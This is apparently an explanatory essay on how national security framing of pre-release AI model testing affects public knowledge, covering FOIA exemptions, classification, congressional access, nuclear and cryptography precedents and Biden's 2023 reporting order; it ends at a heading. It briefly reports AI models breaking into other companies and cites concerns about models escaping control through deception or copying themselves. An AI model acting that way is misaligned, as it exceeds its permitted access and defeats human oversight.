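# Does treating unreleased AI models as a national security matter keep the public in the dark?

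## What is disputed, and how government knowledge is kept from the public

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer's staff usually work with it for weeks or months before anyone else can, learning what it can do, how often its safeguards fail and how it behaves with tools and a network connection. Since 2023, governments, mainly those of the United States and Britain, have learned some of this through pre-release access, which lets them examine a model before its developer releases it. Officials have mostly justified this access by citing the threat of cyberattacks, weapons or foreign rivals, and they have given security agencies a growing share of the work. The national security framing refers to both this justification and the growing role of security agencies. The dispute is about how this framing affects what the public knows.

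Critics argue that treating unreleased AI models as a national security matter leaves the public knowing less. Federal agencies judge new drugs, cars and environmental permits using some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts and journalists can later inspect. Merve Hickok makes this comparison in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) and argues that an intelligence agency offers none of these when it judges an AI model. If the agency misjudges a model or favors one company over another, hardly anyone with a reason to object can find out. On this view, knowledge that would otherwise have become public, or at least open to challenge, stays with a small group of officials and companies, some of whom want the models for military use.

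Defenders reply that nobody owed the government this knowledge and that, put crudely, the alternative to a secret test was no test. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that Washington was directly involved in earlier emerging technologies because it funded and developed them. It did not build the frontier models, and no federal testing law obliged their developers to show them to officials. The Trump administration also opposes most regulation of AI on principle. Security was the one argument that moved both the administration and the companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation used that argument in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). It read the companies' testing agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, as an admission that national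 security could no longer depend on developers' discretion alone. Brianna Rosen told readers of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that classified benchmarks were among several important steps toward managing the risks systematically.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has since joined the critics. In September 2026, it and 27 other organizations, from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, wrote to President Trump about his government's unpublished procedure for reviewing models. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they conceded that officials may have good reasons to withhold some portions, but insisted on seeing its standards, requirements and structure. This doesn't contradict the group's earlier position, because one can accept security as a reason for government access and still reject the secrecy that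 came with it. The central question is whether the government can have that access without the secrecy.

### What there is to know before release

Test results are the most obvious information in dispute. A model's score for finding software flaws means little unless readers also know which tools it had, how many attempts it was allowed, and how much expert help it received. The dispute also covers safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters on what users may ask, and how often determined testers get around them. An account of a safeguard's failure that is detailed enough for an outside expert to check may also be detailed enough for an attacker to copy, so the case for some secrecy is serious here.

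Incidents are different because they have already affected someone. Forlini (2026) noted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI had confirmed in July 2026 that its models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later confirmed three such break-ins by its own models.

Developers also use models internally before selling them, sometimes long before. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney gave an example from August 2025: when OpenAI launched GPT-5, it held back another model for months. That model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Abilities with both civilian and military uses, in hacking or bioweapon design, appear in such internal models first, so release dates are a poor guide to when those abilities emerge. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer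 on internal deployment, treats the practice as a main source of both the benefits and the risks of frontier AI.

The last category is the rules a government uses to judge a model, which set the score at which officials act, who decides, and what follows. These rules describe the government's conduct and only indirectly the model's abilities. Publishing them helps an attacker less than publishing the tests would, but it may still help. Hickok herself grants that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect.

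### Three audiences and four barriers

The public needs enough of this information to judge whether officials and companies are behaving sensibly. Legislators need enough to write laws and supervise agencies, and independent researchers need enough technical detail to repeat a test or find its flaws. Four barriers block access to this information, and they affect different people.

**Classification** is a formal government decision that disclosing information would damage national security. It limits the information to people with clearance and a need to know it. The level depends on the expected harm, from "damage" for Confidential to "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. In June 2026, EO 14409, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, extended classification to a benchmark of models' hacking abilities. Agencies may share the resulting assessments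 with developers and researchers "as appropriate" (*Executive Order 14409*, Federal Register, 2026), so the agencies decide which researchers see them.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal agencies' records, but agencies can withhold records covered by any of nine **FOIA exemptions**. *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (Barczewski, 2024) explains these exemptions for Congress. The act does not cover a company's own files or those of White House bodies that only advise the president, such as the National Security Council. Four of the exemptions matter for AI testing.

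- Exemption 1 covers properly classified records. A connection with national security is not enough, but an agency may classify a previously undisclosed record after a request for it arrives, if a senior official takes part and the agency proceeds document by document.
- Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. The National Security Agency (NSA) has an unusually broad one: under a 1959 provision in the U.S. Code (2019), no law obliges it to disclose its organization, its functions or any information about its activities. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2010) called it well established that this provision qualifies. The NSA can thus refuse an unclassified record about its work on AI models.
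- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from a person or company. Until 2019 the leading test asked whether disclosure would probably hurt the company's competitive position or the government's ability to get such information again. The Supreme Court replaced it with an easier one. Information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.
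- Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, such as drafts and advice from before a decision. It generally does not cover facts, or a policy on which the agency has settled. But it also takes in a privilege for presidential communications, which can protect final documents whole.

How these exemptions would apply to AI records is partly guesswork. A developer's own test report, handed over under a promise of confidentiality, fits exemption 4 almost perfectly. Scores that government testers produced fit it less well, because the agency did not obtain them from anyone outside, although they may reveal information the developer supplied. Exemption 5 may not cover companies' comments on a draft policy, because the federal appeals court in Washington treats an outside adviser as part of the agency only if the adviser has no stake in the outcome, and AI developers plainly have one.

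Most FOIA exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not require it to. Since 2016, an agency has been able to use an exemption only if it foresees a specific harm from disclosure or another law forbids disclosure. It must also release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Another law often does forbid disclosing trade secrets, with criminal penalties. Even so, Hickok's statement that EO 14409 leaves no way to obtain information through FOIA is too strong. The order does not mention FOIA, and a requester can sue if an agency refuses a request, as one has done over the government's review procedure.

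**Nondisclosure contracts** restrict what people who already have the information can share. EO 14409 makes government access to a model subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms. Independent researchers can face similar limits, because a company that gives them access to a model can set conditions on what they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, give the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. If no federal agency is involved in the testing, there is no federal record to request.

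**Plain non-publication** needs no legal ground. EO 14409 also called for a voluntary framework setting out how developers take part in the government's scheme. The order did not make this document classified, but the White House withheld it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Non-publication is the weakest of the barriers in law, but it is strong in practice because an outsider has to know that a document exists, ask for it, wait, and perhaps go to court.

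| Barrier | Public | Legislators | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | No access | Members eligible by office, subject to need to know; few staff | Only with clearance and an agency's consent |
| FOIA exemptions | Agency may refuse; requester may sue | No ground for refusing a chamber or committee; the Justice Department applies them to most individual members | Same as the public |
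| Nondisclosure contracts | Sees only what the parties release | A committee can demand the material | May see the model but publish only what the contract allows |
| Plain non-publication | Must request the document | Can ask; a committee can press harder | Same as the public |

Members of Congress need no security clearance. Holding office makes them eligible for classified information for as long as they serve, as the secrecy expert Steven Aftergood told Roll Call for *When it comes to security clearances, rules for others don't apply* (2021). Their access differs according to their committee seats. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) says the House intelligence committee can give a colleague from outside the committee full access to its holdings, partial access, a briefing or nothing, and may restrict access at the executive branch's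 request. The House Armed Services Committee, by contrast, opens its classified material to any member who asks and has a need to know. Who decides on that need is disputed. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, from the Project On Government Oversight, reports that congressional rules give the decision to the congressional office, while the executive branch claims it for the agency that produced the information.

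Staff face tighter limits. A House member may have two aides with security clearances, but neither may see Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category that protects much intelligence material. If an agency put its AI test results in that category, a representative could have to read them without a technically trained aide. House members also swear not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow, so what they learn does not reach voters or a university expert who might explain it.

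FOIA makes a similar distinction among members of Congress. Agencies may not use its exemptions to withhold information from "Congress", but the Justice Department reads that word as the two chambers and their committees. It treats a request from most individual members much like one from the public, though since 2019 it has said that such requests deserve "sympathetic consideration". A federal appeals court read the word more broadly in 1979, and members of both parties have cited that decision since.

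### Securitization

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out a theory of how an issue comes to be handled in this way. It calls the process securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that ordinary political procedure may be set aside. An actor, usually someone with authority, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor can break rules that would otherwise bind it. Without that acceptance, the attempt is only a "securitizing move". The theory does not address whether the threat is real, and a government can securitize a real danger such as AI-enabled hacking.

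The theory only partly fits unreleased models. The actors are easy to find in the White House, the security agencies and the companies that warn about their own products. The suspended procedure is also fairly easy to find. The law firm Ropes & Gray observed in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that classified criteria escape public notice and comment, in which an agency usually publishes a draft standard and takes objections before settling it. But EO 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement, so the government has set aside less of its normal procedure than when it seizes property or censors newspapers. The audience is also unusual, because in a voluntary scheme the people who must be persuaded are the developers, who can decline to take part. The public need not accept the argument or even hear it in full.

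### Three tests for crowding out

Crowding out is the claim that the security channel causes less to be made public than would otherwise have been. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have been made public without the channel. It is easier to assess when split into two narrower claims, displacement and foreclosure, and compared with the defenders' opposing claim, addition.

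Displacement occurs when information that used to be published no longer is. The evidence would be a series of publications that ended, along with a sign that security was the reason, such as an instruction, an official's explanation, or a transfer of the work to an agency that does not publish. The clearest candidate is CAISI's public reports on models. According to Hickok, days after EO 14409 the administration asked the center to stop issuing them. The loss would be smaller than it looked if companies or other testers went on publishing equivalent results. It also depends on the starting point, which was low. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either, so anything officials published under them was voluntary.

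Foreclosure means that a public channel never gets built because the security channel seems to make it unnecessary. It leaves fewer traces. The best evidence for it would be a worked-out proposal with real backing that legislators or officials dropped for that reason. A place that built a public channel without the national security framing would be weaker evidence, but would still help by showing that one was possible. So would a design that keeps the dangerous part secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* outlines one, in which officials keep their attack tests classified but publish the threshold of computing power or capability that triggers a review, much as export controls already use public measures of processor speed. It would be strong evidence against foreclosure if proposals for public testing had failed before security agencies took an interest,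 for example because the industry opposed them.

Defenders of the security channel need to show that it produced knowledge nobody outside the company would otherwise have had. Nuclear risk is the most plausible case. The National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers, and its staff can compare a model's answers with weapons knowledge that a private tester may not lawfully hold. Good evidence would be a flaw that government testers found and the developer had missed, or a safeguard that the developer changed as a result of the testing. Defenders may struggle to provide this evidence, because the best proof of a secret test's value may also be secret. But a classified finding can make everyone safer without telling the public anything, and the same program can add to what the government knows while reducing what people outside would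 otherwise have learned.

Commercial secrecy confounds all of these tests, because developers would hide a good deal even without government involvement. Apollo Research, an organization that studies AI risks, says that a company using advanced systems only internally can speed up its own research while "sheltered from external oversight and competitors' eyes". So when a test result stays private, the national security framing may not be the reason. Officials have mixed motives too. Forlini found it unclear whether the White House withheld the voluntary framework for security reasons, to avoid outside experts' input, or for some other reason, and a columnist at Semafor suspected that there was not yet much to hide.

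Some evidence can help distinguish these causes, including who asked for the secrecy, whether the information was already private before a security agency became involved, and what the same company discloses under a law that does not rest on national security. In a FOIA suit, the agency may also have to produce a Vaughn index, a list that describes each record it withholds and the exemption it relies on. The exemption suggests whether the secrecy protects the company's interests (exemption 4) or the state's (exemption 1). But an agency can cite both, and the two kinds of secrecy reinforce each other. A government that depends on developers' goodwill for access has a strong reason to promise them confidentiality, and that promise then helps to make their information exempt.

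## Before AI: what happened to public knowledge of nuclear physics and cryptography

Before AI, the United States treated nuclear physics and cryptography, the science of codes, as national security matters while civilians were still working in them. Congress made secrecy the rule in nuclear physics by statute. The National Security Agency had no such statute for cryptography but still tried to restrain outside researchers, and eventually had to ask them to hold back voluntarily. These histories offer some evidence on whether knowledge kept secret for national security is later made public, and on who gets to see it in the meantime.

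### Nuclear physics: secret from birth

Physicists, rather than officials, began the secrecy around nuclear research. German scientists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and in April 1940 American physicists agreed among themselves to stop publishing papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it, according to a history by Arvin Quist that Mark and Scher (2025) quote in *Governing AI R&D*. But the lack of papers also alerted the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov. Early in 1942 he looked through American and British journals, noticed that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and other leading physicists no longer appeared in them, and concluded that the work had become secret. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to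 build a bomb without delay.

After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, of December 1945, listed "free dissemination of basic scientific information" among its main purposes and had a section headed "Dissemination of Information". By April 1946, McMahon's committee had renamed the section "Control of Information" and deleted the principle of free dissemination. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's historian, traced the change in a study appended to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The senators were already more cautious than the scientists, and news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada made them more so. The secretary of war also warned them that the Espionage Act did not cover military information that private individuals discovered on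 their own.

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress created a category of information called restricted data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power, except whatever the new Atomic Energy Commission judged safe to publish. Unlike information classified in the usual way, restricted data was secret until an official decided otherwise, so it became known as "born classified". Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. This is perhaps the fullest American case of securitization, although Congress also told the Commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" on which science depends.

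Scientists outside the program first faced a delay. The Commission inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents, virtually all of which needed review before release, and more than a year passed before any substantial amount came out. In August 1948 the Commission lifted restrictions on mathematics, instruments and most physical and biological research. It kept them on the fission process and the heaviest elements, which effectively ruled out unclassified work on uranium, plutonium or reactors. Congress loosened the system in 1954, largely because industry wanted reactor technology. Companies that accepted the Commission's security rules could then see restricted data in certain categories, but the public still could not.

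Congress had not made clear whether restricted data included discoveries that people made with their own money and no government help. The attorney general thought in 1947 that it probably did. The question became pressing after 1960, when private firms took an interest in gas centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for weapons in small, easily hidden plants. In 1964 the Commission's staff drafted a regulation, known as Part 26, that claimed control over restricted data regardless of who produced it. Before asking for public comment, the Commission showed the draft privately to the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, and revised it to meet the Forum's criticisms point by point. Outsiders did not see a version until 1967. The New York City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union called it an unconstitutional restraint on speech, and the commissioners shelved it in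 1969.

They resorted to contracts without payment, in which a company agreed to follow the secrecy rules. The Commission's lawyers had objected to this idea two years earlier. "Control by a process of negotiation seems an inappropriate method of governing," they wrote, partly because companies that bargained separately, with no published standards, could not count on equal treatment. The objection applies with some force to the American scheme of 2026, in which companies also negotiate their participation and the terms are unpublished.

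### Congress and the hydrogen bomb article

Legislators did much better than scientists under the 1946 act. The act created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could issue subpoenas and hire its own experts, and it received all bills mainly about atomic energy. Defenders of the security channel can fairly cite the committee as proof that secrecy and informed oversight can coexist.

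This proof is limited. The committee's eighteen members were a small fraction of Congress, and being informed did not make them act. When the Commission sent them the attorney general's 1947 letter, which expressed doubts about private research, they took no action. The arrangement also required a statute, because a president can share secrets with legislators by executive order but cannot create a congressional committee with a legal right to receive them.

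Congress dissolved the joint committee in 1977. Two years later, the born-classified rule had its only major test in court. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was about to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that Morland had used only information that any diligent person could find. The government replied that parts of the article had never appeared in print, and that even public facts could become dangerous when combined.

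In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government and barred publication, which he believed no American court had done in this fashion before. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren saw several differences between the cases, most importantly that Congress had passed a statute specifically forbidding the disclosure of restricted data. He also reasoned that later courts could repair the damage to press freedom if he wrongly ruled against the magazine, whereas a wrong ruling against the government might contribute to nuclear war. He saw "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy.

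That last argument is the one people make most often today about AI test results, and it is partly right. A voter does not need a bomb design or a working cyberattack to have a view on arms control or AI policy. But Morland and his editor wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security, and the technical details were their evidence. A rule that keeps such details secret also prevents outsiders from judging whether the secrecy works.

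The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The government gave up after other publications printed the information, and the article appeared in November 1979 (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive Inc*). No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning. The government had itself helped to spread what it wanted to hide when the secretary of defense swore in a public affidavit that Morland had described the bomb's basic principles correctly. Department of Energy rules forbade weapons experts to confirm such information. When four scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory complained about this to Senator John Glenn, officials classified their letter. A national publication printed it in full before officials released it in March 1980, the day before a House hearing on the case.

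The House Committee on Government Operations lacked the joint committee's privileges, and at that hearing and others it struggled to get answers. Witnesses from the Energy Department declined to discuss the merits because the Justice Department was considering prosecutions, and the Justice Department declined because the case was still before the court. Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the threat of using the law, rather than the law itself, had become the government's key weapon. The Energy Department's deputy general counsel conceded that this "may very well be true". Restricted data is still a legal category. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires continuous review of what belongs in it, but the presumption of secrecy that Congress adopted in 1946 is still in place more than seven decades after the United States lost its monopoly on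 the bomb.

### Cryptography: asking researchers to hold back

Until the 1970s, cryptography was largely a government field. Computers and electronic banking then created civilian demand for codes, and university mathematicians began to publish research on them. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains why this research alarmed the NSA. It might lead foreign governments to adopt codes that the agency could not break, or to notice that their existing codes were weak. It might also expose flaws in American codes, and some of the equipment in use dated from soon after the Second World War.

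The National Security Agency (NSA) first tried to control funding for cryptography research. According to Pierce's *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984), the agency claimed in 1975 that it alone could fund this research and that the National Science Foundation's grants were illegal. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for this. In April 1977, two NSA officials suggested to the foundation's staff that a presidential directive gave the agency control of the field. The staff answered that they had looked into this two years earlier and that no such directive existed. They agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals, on the condition that they would disregard any objection that came without reasons.

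In the same year an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that speakers at a coming symposium might break the law on arms exports. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any part in this, and a Senate committee concluded that the employee had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some graduate students' papers to make sure that their universities would provide legal backing. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device he had tried to patent. He faced two years in prison if he disclosed how the device worked, and the order included no justification or information on how to appeal. After protests, the government withdrew the order within about two months.

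The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the law behind Davida's order, is the clearest evidence for the critics' complaint that secrecy outlasts the reasons for it. Congress allowed orders to stay in force without review until six months after the end of the national emergency that President Truman had proclaimed during the Korean War. The emergency lasted for decades, so the orders went unreviewed until March 1979, and for the last twenty of those years there were never fewer than about 4,100 of them. In one case, the Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles in 1970, but the order on the patent application lasted until 1975. When a new law made agencies renew their orders or let them lapse, the NSA cancelled 62 in a single year and kept seven.

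By 1978 the NSA's legal position was weak, because the Justice Department had advised the White House that using the arms export rules to restrain private cryptographers' publications was unconstitutional. That advice was kept from the public for nearly two years, until a House subcommittee published it. Inman meanwhile asked for talks with the universities. The American Council on Education, a universities' association, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group worked without security clearances, so the academics had to accept that publication was dangerous without seeing the classified evidence. As late as September 1980, more than two years after the Justice Department wrote its opinion, the academics had not received copies, though Pierce records that the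 NSA had told them it existed.

In 1981 the group turned down a compulsory system and proposed a voluntary one, which worked as follows.

1. The NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they sent them to a journal.
2. It returned each manuscript promptly with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, and explained them "to the extent feasible".
3. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
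4. Neither the author nor the journal had to accept the result, or to take part at all.

Davida, a member, dissented. He thought nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be the first step toward a compulsory one.

Accounts differ on how well the voluntary review scheme worked. Wallerstein counted about 46 manuscripts submitted by 1982, and reported that the NSA objected to two and that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. The number of submissions was respectable for a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year. Two years later, Pierce called the scheme a failure, quoting the journalist James Bamford's judgment that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both the NSA was unhappy. It worried that a single "blockbuster" paper could slip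 through because authors were free to skip the review, and that journals might publish a paper while the NSA was still reading it. Researchers resented having a censor, even a polite one. The scheme bound neither side, and when cooperation disappointed the NSA, it threatened to enforce restrictive laws instead.

The government acted on such threats in August 1982, when three federal departments invoked the arms export rules to have more than 100 unclassified papers removed from a conference on optical engineering in San Diego. This was a clear case of displacement, since researchers had been about to present the work. Cryptography escaped such displacement. Banks and other businesses wanted strong codes, and Wallerstein noted that too much secrecy could harm national security by leaving those businesses exposed to sabotage. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the export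 rules that stopped him from freely publishing an encryption program, and a federal court accepted that such software could count as speech. The government withdrew before the Supreme Court could decide the matter, as Mark and Scher recount.

Defenders can correctly say that a security agency's close interest did not prevent an open science of cryptography, and that the public lost very little through the agency's voluntary review, in which only two of 46 papers were contested. But the openness owed more to researchers who refused to cooperate, to commercial demand and to doubts about the law than to the agency's restraint. It also mattered that the researchers held the knowledge themselves and could publish it without anyone's permission.

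### Three attempts at a general rule

The quarrels of the early 1980s led the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation to sponsor a National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The Corson report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), concluded that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had got there through universities or open scientific communication. The report was cautious about copying the cryptography scheme in other fields. In an appendix, Wallerstein noted that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers and few troublesome papers, and that the agency reviewing them understood the subject because it used codes every day. In most fields, officials would find it far harder to tell which papers were dangerous.

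President Reagan turned the report's general approach into policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. An agency that wants to control such research must classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. The agency may not restrict unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

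The rule is attractive because it removes the middle ground between classified and unrestricted research. Classification has procedures, levels and officials who answer for it, whereas a warning letter or a hint about export law has none. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* described the directive as a milestone. Another article of the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, pointed out a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum, and the exception for statutes leaves export law in force. Still, the rule has lasted, and Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021), a staff guide updated in 2025, continues to use the directive's definition.

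Reagan's directive does not help much with frontier models, because it expressly separates fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development, the category that a company's unreleased model falls into. It is the one American rule that forces officials to either classify knowledge or leave it alone, and it does not cover the laboratories where most knowledge about frontier AI now originates. The voluntary framework of 2026 is unclassified but unpublished, the kind of in-between status that the directive ruled out for universities.

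The last attempt addressed government secrecy as a whole. In 1994 Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its unanimous report of March 1997 described secrecy as a form of government regulation. The report's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* observed that Americans know governments tend to over-regulate, but that with secrecy "the public cannot know the extent or the content of the regulation". People harmed by a foolish secret usually don't know it exists, so they can't complain about it the way a factory owner can complain about a safety rule. Secrecy therefore lacks the pressure that limits other regulation.

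Issues in Science and Technology's *Summer 1997 Update* (1997) put the stock of classified material at more than 1.5 billion pages. Officials were still taking around 3 million new classification actions a year, a record low. The page count doesn't show how many of those pages deserved protection, and the commissioners accepted that some secrecy saves lives.

Their remedies included a statute to govern classification, which rested mainly on presidential orders. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that they also wanted secrets to expire after 10 years unless an agency certified a continuing need, and after 30 years unless it could demonstrate that disclosure would do harm. The NSA's cancelled patent orders suggest that such deadlines would have worked. Congress did not pass the statute, and twenty years later a witness from the National Security Archive, a private group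 that collects declassified records, told legislators that most of the recommendations had never been carried out.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In 1946 Congress made the government the owner of all fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. Most nuclear secrets therefore belonged to the government, and the Atomic Energy Commission had all the information and could share it with Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. AI companies own their models, so even a committee with the joint committee's right to be "fully and currently informed" would learn only what government agencies had managed to find out.

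Private ownership also makes it harder to impose a born-classified rule on AI, under which research would be classified from the moment it was created. Mark and Scher propose the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but they expect courts to find such a restraint on speech unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The rule would apply to people who had received neither money nor secrets from the government. The Atomic Energy Commission spent five years redrafting Part 26 without settling how to treat people in that position.

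The other major difference is that AI companies sell their product to the public. Readers could not check Morland's description of the hydrogen bomb against a real one, but anyone with an account can test a released model. Secrecy about what a released model can do should therefore last weeks or months rather than decades, which makes the critics' nuclear comparison seem overdrawn. But customers of a closed model see only its answers, after the developer has added safeguards, whereas cryptographers can examine all of a published algorithm. Customers also learn nothing about models that the company keeps for itself. Testing after release also cannot establish what officials knew beforehand. A researcher who finds in March that a model can break into a power company's network still does not know whether the government's testers found the same thing in January and let the release go ahead.

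## 2023 and 2024: the first US government access to unreleased models

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the US government its first legal right to learn about frontier models before their release. Most of the order concerned ordinary government matters such as consumer protection, discrimination, jobs and privacy. But its requirement that companies report on models in training rested on a defense statute, which affected who could read the reports.

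### Reports on models in training

Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier AI, so Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute meant to keep American industry able to supply the armed forces. Section 705 of the act, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony from any person when this helps to administer the act. In 2003 Congress added that this power covers studies of whether industry can support the national defense.

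Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from any company that was developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". As the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines it, the term covers large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The examples were models that help non-experts make weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Companies had to report:

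- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency within the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to give the government any results they had on four subjects, which covered most of what a worried outsider would have wanted to know: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and models copying themselves.

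Because nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, Biden tied the reporting duty to the computing power used in training. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This test was to apply until the Commerce Department could define a better one.

Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text (2 × 10^13). Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The total is then roughly

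6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is 20 percent over the threshold, so the company must report. The result depends on how one counts. Commerce later specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If it had counted the pair as one, the same training run would have come to 6 × 10^25 and escaped the duty.

Biden also required reports from anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would finish the example training run in about two weeks.

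With a computing threshold, a company knows before it starts training whether it will have to report, and outsiders can check the arithmetic. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model from fewer operations. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

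### The quarterly rule and its military rationale

On January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed to make the reporting permanent. The draft, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required a company to email the department every quarter if it was conducting a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months. The department would then have sent questions for the company to answer within 30 days. A company that had reported and had nothing further to declare would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

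Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and acknowledged that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use". The rule was therefore aimed at the next generation of models.

Commerce published the threshold and the topics of the questions in this proposal, and gave the public a month to object. The exact questions would have gone only to the companies, but the public would have known which models the government was asking about and broadly what it asked. This shows that a program based on national defense can publish its criteria, at least when the criterion is an amount of computing power rather than a score on a hacking test. EO 14409 later replaced this kind of public trigger with a classified one.

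Because Commerce was acting under the defense statute, it had to present its questions about safety as an inquiry into military supply. It argued that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were already using AI, so the government had to be ready to ensure that American models "are available to the defense industrial base". It said it needed safety test results partly to judge which models the defense industry could rely on, and cybersecurity details partly to judge which were secure enough to build into weapons and other equipment. It also mentioned that foreign adversaries or terrorists might misuse the models, but presented this as a danger the defense industry had to prepare for.

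This supports the critics' complaint that the security channel ties oversight to military use. That tie was partly a legal formality, because Biden's order listed the same tests under the heading of safe and reliable AI. But the reasons an agency gives for collecting information limit how it can later use that information. A department that asks about a model to help the defense industry has no evident duty to tell parents, hospitals or software companies what it learns.

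### Why the public could not read the reports

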